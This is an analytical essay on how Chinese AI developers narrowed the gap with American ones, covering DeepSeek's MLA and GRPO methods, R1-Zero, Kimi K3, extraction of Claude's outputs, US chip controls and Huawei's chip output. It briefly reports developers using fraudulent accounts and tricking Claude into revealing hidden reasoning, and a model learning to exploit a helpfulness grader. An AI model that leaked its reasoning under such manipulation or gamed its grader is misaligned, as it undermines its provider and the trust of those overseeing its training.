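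V3 needs 70 KB of cache per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), compared with 327 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The models differ in other ways too, so MLA may not account for the whole difference. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the caches would take up about 7 GB, 33 GB and 52 GB. An H800 has 80 GB of memory, and the chips must also hold the model's parameters. With a smaller cache, the same chips can serve more users at once or handle longer documents. They can also generate more attempts during reinforcement learning, which is useful to a developer that cannot buy more chips.

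### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek also reduced the memory and computation needed for reinforcement learning, with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) that it published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to whether each attempt went better or worse than expected. The standard method, PPO, trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an attempt will go. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at DeepSeek explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. Its predictions are also less reliable for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or abandon what it wrote at the start.

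GRPO has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer with the rest of the group. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers a maths question 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. A single right answer out of 16 would score +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question counts for more.

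GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it uses less compute. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on maths problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. That tuning takes compute, as does PPO's critic.

*DeepSeekMath* appeared in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek therefore cannot have learned the method from a reasoning model's outputs.

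### The changes that Moonshot credits for Kimi K3

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents the model as built on two changes to the architecture, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and Attention Residuals.

KDA saves more memory than MLA. MLA stores less for each token, but its cache still grows with the length of the text. In most of K3's attention layers, each head instead keeps a single table of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The table stays the same size however long the text is, so it cannot hold every detail of a long one, which is presumably why Moonshot did not use KDA in all the layers. In Moonshot's tests of an earlier model with KDA, the cache shrank by up to 75%, and the model generated text up to six times faster with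 million-token inputs.

Attention Residuals let each layer in K3 draw selectively on earlier layers, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Normally, each layer receives the sum of all the earlier layers' outputs, with equal weight.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, credits the new architecture with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, which would mean getting the same improvement from about 40% of the compute. But *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the figure also includes better training and data recipes. If the better data included answers from Claude, some of the gain came from extraction. Moonshot has not separated the architecture's contribution from the data's.

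### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero proves

R1-Zero is the best evidence that a Chinese developer can produce a reasoning model without a teacher model. Guo and colleagues started with V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They gave the model maths, programming and logic problems with checkable answers, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. They used simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format. They did not reward the content of the reasoning, so the model could develop its own methods.

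The model trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it attempted 32 questions 16 times each, making about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of worked solutions from R1-Zero, had people and V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result. DeepSeek then did more reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and chatting, but hardly better at competition maths.

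| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, percentile) | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general chat, win rate) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

These results weaken the theory that DeepSeek needed o1's hidden reasoning to build R1, but the same experiment shows how useful a teacher model can be. The model that became R1 scored 59.0% on the AIME after fine-tuning on the thousands of rewritten solutions, before any reinforcement learning of its own. R1-Zero could supply those solutions only after a long training run. A developer that can take good reasoning traces from another company's model gets much of the benefit without that run.

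R1-Zero's results also don't rule out that its base model, V3-Base, benefited from American models. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a "significant number" of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. The pre-training data also contained a lot of worked reasoning. DeepSeek thinks this helped, because the base model could already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from and improve.

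Picking up stray model answers from the web is not extraction, and American developers that collect the same pages pick them up too. But these answers now make it almost impossible to run a test free of borrowed data. Microsoft recently trained a model to develop its own reasoning from scratch, but Millidge doubts that the company removed every borrowed trace from the training data, because so many are now on the internet.

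R1-Zero's method also works best where a program can check the answer. Guo and colleagues say that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. They had not applied reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale because checking each attempt took too long. R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering. Anthropic says that Moonshot and MiniMax were using Claude for this kind of programming work a year later.

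### Could other data replace American outputs?

Millidge argues that American developers distil too, but from people. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts in maths, medicine, finance and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. American developers buy the results and train on them. Chinese developers get similar material from American models and from each other's, which is far cheaper and easier than managing thousands of experts. Millidge says Zyphra distils from models for the same reason. But China has plenty of experts, so its developers could pay for the same work at home.

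A large technology company could plausibly pay experts to write a fine-tuning dataset. Lambert puts a typical one at around a million prompts with good answers, and if each answer took an expert an hour, 500 people could write them all in a year. Replacing everything that Chinese developers collect from Claude with expert-written answers would be much harder, since Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone. Many of those exchanges may be of little value, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

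The comparison with human experts also leaves out reinforcement learning. Claude's answers reflect both the worked examples that Anthropic bought and the compute it later spent on reinforcement learning. A Chinese developer that paid its own experts would replace the examples but would still have to do the rest of the training. Millidge thinks Chinese developers can do this, and that they don't strictly need examples from anyone. As a last resort, a developer can have its model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the best answers. Millidge concedes that this is "a bit inefficient in compute", which is a bigger drawback for a company that is short of chips.

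Lambert thinks extracted answers are most useful when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt test. After that, he argues, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and run a lot of reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's summary, Z.ai's recipe for GLM-5 has three rounds of reinforcement learning after the first fine-tuning. How much each stage contributes to the finished model is disputed.

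Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Two groups that publish their training data, OpenThoughts and Lambert's own Olmo team, have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model has worked best. If that holds for Chinese developers, an open-weight model could often replace Claude as the teacher. They still would not be fully independent of American outputs, because some of the best open-weight models come from developers accused of extraction.

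Lambert's judgement that DeepSeek was barely using Claude also needs updating, because Anthropic's September count of DeepSeek's exchanges was about 80 times its February count of 150,000. In February, Interconnects called the effect of those 150,000 exchanges on DeepSeek's next model negligible, and in August Lambert still described the samples DeepSeek and others had taken for reinforcement learning as very few. The argument about teachers doesn't depend on these numbers.

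### Which developers rely on extraction

Xu visited most of the leading Chinese AI developers in 2026, including the three that Anthropic accused in February of distilling its models. In Interconnected, Xu divides them into independent companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and teams inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed. Xu argues that the independent companies distill other developers' models because they lack good data, while the teams inside large companies can use data from their parent companies' products.

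Xu also disputes the common belief that China has a data advantage. China has no full equivalent of Scale or Mercor, and one team told Xu's group that it had tried Chinese data suppliers and found their work poor. This fits CNAS's view that Chinese developers get such data from American models, and means that Millidge's substitute is not yet available on the scale needed. But Xu expects suppliers to appear if developers need them, because the business is easy to enter and far simpler than making advanced chipmaking machines. If they do, an end to extraction would be a temporary setback, felt mostly by the independents.

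About four months after Anthropic's February disclosure, Xu wrote that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies' developers. Later evidence contradicts that. Alibaba and Xiaomi together account for about 80% of the exchanges in Anthropic's September counts, though the counts cover different periods. Xiaomi's case especially weakens Xu's explanation, because the company had its own users' questions but still used Claude to get answers.

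Xu could reply that a company can extract heavily without needing to. A large company can afford to extract more, and might lose less if it had to stop. ByteDance and Tencent, which have huge stores of user data, are also absent from both Anthropic's September list and the joint advisory. Still, the evidence does not support a simple division between independents that extract and large companies that don't.

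### The charge of double standards

The Commerce Ministry answered the joint advisory on September 9. In the translation published by National Law Review (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson said American companies' own reports show that they "extensively distill Chinese models". The ministry also called the geographical restrictions in American user agreements unfair, accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

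American developers also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American company, says it began fine-tuning its Inkling model on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5", which Moonshot developed. The company says this first step took a small fraction of the fine-tuning compute and that most of the rest went to reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. It is therefore fair to say that Nemotron was trained extensively on Chinese outputs, but that description is probably too strong for Inkling.

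Fudan University also cites Composer 2, from the American coding company Cursor, as an example. Cursor made it by further training Kimi K2.5 itself, so it is not really a case of distillation.

The ministry's comparison leaves out permission. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 for others to run and build on. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the Chinese developers are accused of using fraudulent accounts to access it and tricking the model into revealing its hidden reasoning. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a resulting loop in which Chinese developers allegedly distill closed American models and then publish open-weight models that American companies may lawfully learn from. Inkling may therefore have learned a little from Claude through Kimi.

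Court proceedings between Elon Musk and OpenAI offer a stronger example than the ministry's. A lawyer asked Musk whether his AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered "Partly." OpenAI's models are closed, and its terms generally forbid using them to build competitors. Lambert calls this a grey area that American providers have rarely policed, and thinks most smaller American developers have done some of it. Lambert would use the terms jailbreaking or abuse, instead of distillation, when Chinese developers get round a provider's protections, and hopes Washington will not rush into new policies. The lax enforcement supports a narrower charge of double standards: that American companies began to treat a common breach of their terms as an attack once the main offenders were Chinese.

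Inkling helps to test a claim by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling scores 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming work, against 51.3% for Kimi K2.5, one of the models it learned from. Inkling does worse than Kimi on some other tests. A model can evidently overtake one it learned from in some skills if its developer adds enough training of its own.

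### How much of the catch-up the innovations explain

MLA and GRPO are real advances, and anyone can check how they work. But outsiders can't tell how much of the catch-up these advances caused without knowing how good V3 or K3 would have been with the same data and an ordinary design. Counts of exchanges likewise don't measure how much distillation contributed.

The companies also choose what to publish. Publishing a clever architecture attracts engineers and customers, while a detailed account of the training data could expose a company to sanctions or lawsuits. When Moonshot announced K3, it described the architecture but not the training data. Technical reports therefore tend to make a developer's own engineering look more important than borrowed data, even if every statement in them is true.

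The defenders of this view have a stake in the debate. The Chinese government is trying to protect its companies from sanctions. Zyphra distils from other models, and the Olmo team has used both open and closed models as teachers, so strict rules against distillation could affect Millidge's and Lambert's work. Both are open about this. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the defenders' estimates of how little extraction matters, but they don't affect R1-Zero's results or the size of V3's cache.

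Another objection is that rivals can copy whatever Chinese developers publish. South Korea's A.X K2, part of a government project to build a national model, uses MLA and took its number of attention heads partly from Moonshot's findings, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Thinking Machines says that Inkling's design for dividing work among specialised parts of the network "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". This borrowing shows that the ideas are good, but it also makes them a poor explanation for a shrinking gap, since any developer that adopts MLA can do more with its chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a more efficient method helps a developer with less compute to catch up only if it helps that developer much more than its richer rivals.

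Some Chinese innovations are more useful to developers with fewer or worse chips. Much of V3's design works around the slow links between H800s, a problem that American companies with unrestricted chips don't have. American companies may also have found similar savings earlier and kept them secret. If so, the Chinese work closed a gap that outsiders didn't know about.

Sequoia takes a middle position. It credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong pre-trained models, and says distillation does not explain their whole lead over American open-weight models. But it argues that distillation shortens the costly last stretch of development, from a strong base model to one near the frontier. Models near the frontier differ mainly in that last stretch, so distillation could account for a good part of Chinese developers' position in the rankings even if they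 built most of their models' capabilities themselves.

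## The view that chip controls cannot hold the lead, whatever explains the catch-up

Some critics of the chip controls expect the American lead to shrink whether Chinese developers progressed through distillation or through their own work, and several think the controls make it shrink faster. The best known is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who resigned on November 12, 2026 and returned 11 days later. In a written statement to House committees on December 1, published in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, Huang warned that restricting American suppliers can give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow and develop rival technology. Nvidia would profit from looser rules. Huang complained last year that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News'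 *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

Critics who don't sell chips make similar arguments. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, says a complete American ban could give Huawei more of the Chinese market (IBTimes Australia's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*). CSIS reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about the controls. Ren, who had good reason to sound confident in front of Xi, also said he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

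### Useless, or too costly?

The claim that the controls do nothing is different from the claim that they do more harm than good. If they did nothing, Chinese developers would have built roughly the same models even with all the Nvidia chips they could afford. Developers leaving good chips idle would be evidence of this, as would a developer getting many more chips and improving no faster. So far the evidence suggests otherwise. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. We can't tell from a shortage how much better the models would be without it, but a shortage is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls do nothing.

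Huang's claim is about costs, and his testimony assumes that chips make a difference. In his statement to the House, he concedes that some sales should not go ahead and says that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that China wants the most sophisticated AI chips (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

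To show that the controls do more harm than good, critics would have to estimate how much weaker Huawei would be if Nvidia had kept selling freely in China, what American companies would have done with the revenue, and how much a delay to Chinese AI is worth. They would also have to choose a period to measure, because the controls delay Chinese AI first and strengthen Huawei later. Huang's House statement contains no such estimates. Defenders of the controls don't promise a permanent lead. CSIS, which supports the controls, says they can "at best slow and disrupt" chip smuggling and China's efforts to build its own alternative to Nvidia.

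### Scarcity and efficiency

One argument is that a chip shortage makes engineers more efficient. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) argues that strict controls on a narrow range of technology can push rivals to innovate in ways that erode the American advantage. It also argues that a system designed to keep weapons technology from countries such as Iran and North Korea works poorly against the world's second-largest economy. It calculates that DeepSeek's training methods could achieve the reported efficiency on the 2,048 H800s the company said it used. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wants much tighter controls, but it also concludes that hardware limits have shaped Chinese models without stopping them.

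DeepSeek has kept making its models more efficient. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its newest family of models, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation as the earlier V3.2 to produce each token when working with a million-token text, and its KV cache is a tenth of the size.

CSIS accepts that such gains are real but doubts that they weaken the case for controls. Algorithms were already improving quickly before DeepSeek became famous. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms and more compute together give a 13.8-fold gain in a year, while better algorithms alone give a threefold gain.

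DeepSeek also used some of its efficiency gains to build a bigger model. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, though the House committee describes Chinese models as lightweight. It uses 49 billion parameters for each token, more than V3.2 used, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Amodei said companies use efficiency gains this way, and DeepSeek's choice suggests that it could have used more chips if it had had them.

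Scarcity probably influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for. To use that as an argument against the controls, critics would need evidence that the savings gave Chinese developers more than the missing chips would have. The calculation from Virginia shows only that DeepSeek's account of V3 is plausible.

### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Huawei chips?

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. *Part 2*, an article in the AI Proem newsletter, says Huang's argument about Huawei "looks more rational after V4", because the controls give China a stronger incentive to build its own chips and software.

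Huawei's Ascend chips can run V4. According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks before the release to adapt its software, but had not given Nvidia or AMD the same chance. TrendForce reports that chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers could run V4 from the day it came out. In the past, only Nvidia's chips could run a new model on its release day, and others took months.

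Accounts of V4's original training conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model. The South China Morning Post describes Huawei's work on V4 as being for inference (running a finished model) and says leading Chinese models still depend on American chips for training. DeepSeek's technical report fits the second account better. DeepSeek tested one method, for spreading the model's specialised parts across many chips, on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, but the speed-ups it reports are for running the model, including to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. The report's description of the backward pass, a calculation done only in training, refers to "SMs", the processing units in Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek therefore probably did most of the pre-training on Nvidia hardware, though it may have used some Ascends.

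Other engineers have since trained V4 further on Ascends. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes adapting V4-Pro to planning problems such as scheduling and transport. The engineers used Ascend 910C chips, at least 1,000 according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. With the standard open-source setup, the chips did useful work at only 11.67% of their theoretical peak. The engineers raised this to 34.22% by rewriting much of the low-level software and reorganising how the chips shared the work. They then gave the model more pre-training on specialised text and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples. Its average score on four planning tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

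Ascends can therefore train a model of this size, given enough engineering. Training V4 from scratch would be a much larger job. Epoch AI says that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale the chips spend more of their time waiting for data from each other. AI Proem also warns against claiming that China can now train frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

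### How many chips can Huawei make?

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Its output is still small beside Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much calculation as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In total computing power, Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

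The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI worked out Huawei's 2026 output from the memory it could obtain for each kind of chip.

| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
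| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and half use memory too slow for many jobs. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

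Some forecasts of Huawei's potential are much higher. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, is of little use in an AI chip without memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows. If Huawei relies on Chinese supplies, it expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times. Together, those two advantages would leave Huawei producing about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

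McGuire's earlier forecast holds up fairly well. In December 2025 he calculated that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was also making more and better chips. He expected this even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate he knew of, and two million in 2026. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000 in 2025.

None of this refutes Huang's argument, which is about the long run. Huawei's revenue helps pay for research, and every customer that moves to Ascend gives engineers a reason to improve its software. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which could partly make up for its older manufacturing methods. But the controls that hold Huawei back most are on chipmaking machines and memory, and the United States could keep those while relaxing the controls on finished chips, which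 Huang wants to sell.

Selling more finished chips to China would hurt Huawei only if customers there bought them instead of Huawei's Ascend chips. At present they would probably buy both. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company could not meet demand even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year until at least 2028.

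The Chinese government may not let American chips displace Huawei's. It made technological self-reliance a goal in 2015, well before the chip controls, and it now limits H200 imports. The House committee quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". If Beijing keeps to that aim, Nvidia's sales would help Chinese developers in the meantime without making China permanently dependent on American chips.

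### Open-weight models

The controls can keep chips out of China, but they cannot recall a published model. Anyone who can rent enough compute can download a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro that has no safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. The files are on Hugging Face, which Nvidia owns. Nvidia also publishes open models, so its support for them is partly commercial.

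Whoever downloads a model doesn't need the chips that trained it. The Shenzhen institute, for example, built on V4, and DeepSeek had already paid for the pre-training. After the institute's additional training, the smaller V4-Flash scored about four percentage points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini on the planning tests.

In *Ban the H20*, a 2025 article for ChinaTalk, Venkat Somala replies that people still need chips to run the models. Reasoning models and agents write far more text per task than earlier chatbots did, and developers can train new models on that text. Somala therefore wanted the United States to extend the controls to chips such as Nvidia's H20, which was slower than the H100 at training but faster at some kinds of inference.

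How well this reply works depends on what the model is used for. DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's parameters at four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 GB, which would fill the memory of ten H800s before counting the KV cache. A university or a military unit can get a few dozen chips, but serving millions of customers or running thousands of agents day and night takes far more. Chip controls can therefore limit commercial and industrial use of an open-weight model, but they do little to prevent harms that require only one copy, such as a small group using it to find weaknesses in software.

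The controls may also affect how good the published models are. DeepSeek judges that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the frontier by about three to six months. If more chips would have closed that gap, the controls have also delayed improvements to the models everyone else can download.

### Small models for military and police use

Many military and industrial jobs don't need a near-frontier model. A camera that recognises faces or a program that sorts messages can use a small model, and distillation is a cheap way to make one. The House committee points out that US controls cover only the most advanced data-centre chips, not the ones that power Chinese robots.

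*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Sunny Cheung, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reviews dozens of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026. Engineers at a smart-city institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group distilled large security models to run on the processors inside street cameras, which can pick out faces in crowds in poor light. Researchers at the North University of China distilled Claude into a text classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media. Cheung also describes the military project that used GPT-3.5 to summarise code, and thinks the unit behind it may belong to the Rocket Force. The project's researchers found that the small model's summaries did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision.

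Some of Cheung's evidence is weaker than it looks. Three footnotes seem to be in the wrong order, so they cite papers on other subjects. Cheung also presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation attacks from model providers. Its title describes a backdoor attack in federated learning, in which one of several parties training a shared model secretly tampers with it. That is a different problem from extracting Claude's or GPT's outputs. These errors don't affect the camera or code-summary examples.

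The examples support the critics on narrow tasks. Chip controls could hardly have stopped the military unit from distilling GPT-3.5, because OpenAI's chips produced the summaries and the student model was small. The teachers for the street cameras seem to have been Chinese models, so a chip shortage could at most have made those teachers weaker. Blocking extraction would not have affected the cameras directly either. Cheung concludes that distilling Western models plays a problematic but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI.

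Defenders of the controls can reply that armed forces also want large models, for example to analyse intelligence from many sources or to run agents in cyber operations. Those uses need many more chips, and a small model that imitates a large one on a single task can't replace it on all the others. Cheung's papers provide limited evidence of how much this matters. Many propose uses without showing that anyone has adopted them, and because Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, the experiments mostly involved models from 2023 and 2024.

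## How much extracted outputs add to a model

Nathan Lambert and CNAS agree that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but they disagree about how much this improves the finished models. CNAS argues that extracting outputs lets a developer make larger gains at each step of training than it could alone, and that each gain makes the next one easier. Lambert thinks it gives a developer a useful start but leaves most of the work still to do.

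Nobody outside the companies can train a leading Chinese model with and without the extracted data, but researchers have run smaller tests on open-weight models. In these tests, a teacher's outputs greatly improve small students. A large student may gain much less, because it can learn more from its own attempts.

### What a developer can use a teacher for

**Example answers.** A developer can fine-tune its model on the teacher's answers instead of paying people to write answers or running a large model of its own to generate them. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used 22,000 H100-hours to generate 1.2 million answers with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 25,000 hours on older, slower A100s. Extracting the answers would have saved only the H100-hours. In earlier trials, the team bought sets of 31,600 answers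 through DeepSeek's API for only about $300 each.

The developer still has to choose the questions and fit the answers into the rest of its training. According to Interconnects, researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

Training on reasoning traces improves a model much more than training on answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compared the two using Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. After training on questions and final answers alone, the model solved 3.4% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it solved between 52% and 55%. Much of that gain probably came from learning to write out its working at all, which it could have learned from almost any competent model's traces. On the harder MATH problems, traces raised the score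 only from 11.3% to between 12.1% and 16.3%.

The length of the traces matters too. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned a student on 12,000 examples with traces averaging about 11,600 tokens, and it averaged 51.4 across several maths, science and programming tests. When they removed the passages in which the teacher questions and rechecks its work, the traces shrank to about 300 tokens and the student's average fell to 26.3. This helps explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek went to such trouble to recover Claude's raw reasoning. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries of traces still teach a student something, but less than the full text.

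Models can clean training data by removing duplicates, junk and subtle errors. Interconnects describes most distillation as this kind of work, where a model processes a lot of text to produce a few good training tokens. Many APIs can do it, so a developer that lost access to Claude could probably use another, though one is usually best.

Removing wrong or poor answers doesn't always improve a model. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of doing it, and none clearly beat training on all the answers. Choosing better questions raised average scores by 4 to 6 points, but the researchers used GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini to choose them, and both were far from the frontier.

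**Task creation.** Lambert says finding prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set. The hardest prompts to make are those that need a carefully designed environment, such as the files, tools and tests for a programming job, so that the developer can reuse them in reinforcement learning (RL). A strong model can write many of these, but the developer has to check that they work.

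DeepSeek did this with its own model when it trained R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company collected more than 7,600 competitive programming problems but could not get the official tests for them. It had its V2.5 model write programs that generated tests, discarded any test that a correct solution failed, and kept those that caught wrong solutions. Model-written questions can also be as good as human-written ones. In Guha and colleagues' trials, the best set of model-written maths questions led to an average maths score of 58.8, and the best human-written set to 58.5.

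**Grading.** In reinforcement learning (RL), a program can grade a sum, but grading a larger piece of work can require a very capable model. CNAS gives the example of converting a codebase to another programming language without breaking its features. A developer that uses another company's model as the grader doesn't have to build one, but its own model must still generate all the attempts being graded.

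It also needs many grades. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If each exchange graded one attempt, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have covered less than 3% of them, while the 12.1 million it counted over two weeks in July would have been enough to grade every attempt twice. Lambert doubts that developers use the strongest models this way, because it would cost too much and because model graders are unreliable.

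Graders can be unreliable. When DeepSeek trained a model against one that scored helpfulness, the grades kept rising while the model's results on programming problems got worse. For R1, it therefore used such graders only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A developer could spend less by having Claude grade only a sample of answers and training its own grader on those grades, but its model could learn to exploit that grader too.

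### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

In its February disclosure, Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so 16 million exchanges would total 160 to 400 billion tokens.

| Data | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude exchanges disclosed in February | 160–400 billion |
| Fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 | 20 billion |
| Fine-tuning set for DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 billion |
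| Pre-training data for DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion |

The figure for Olmo 3 comes from Interconnects. For R1, *DeepSeek-R1* lists 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens. CNAS puts the total at 6.4 billion tokens and cites Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's note gives about 4 billion, which fits DeepSeek's numbers.

By this estimate, the three companies extracted 8 to 20 times as much text as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained. Interconnects says that a developer could reasonably use a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's, and that the extracted data could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training.

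The same method gives implausibly high totals for the September counts. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, 190 million exchanges would total 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens, or up to a third of DeepSeek's pre-training data for V3. The companies almost certainly did not get that much usable text.

One reason is that a programming agent usually sends the whole conversation again with each request. If a session has 40 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the exchanges contain 820,000 tokens in total, but only 40,000 are new. Developers also discard many outputs. For R1's reasoning examples, DeepSeek generated several answers to each question, kept only the correct ones, and removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read. An exchange used to grade an answer or remove a duplicate may add nothing to the training text.

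Other errors make the count too low. Anthropic can count only the traffic it detected on its own models, so the count leaves out whatever the same companies took from GPT or Gemini.

However, the volume of outputs probably did not limit these developers. At 10,000 tokens each, Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges, the smallest count in September, would total about 4 billion tokens, roughly the size of R1's whole fine-tuning set. The developers' gains depended more on what they asked for and how they used the outputs.

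### What students learned from ChatGPT and R1

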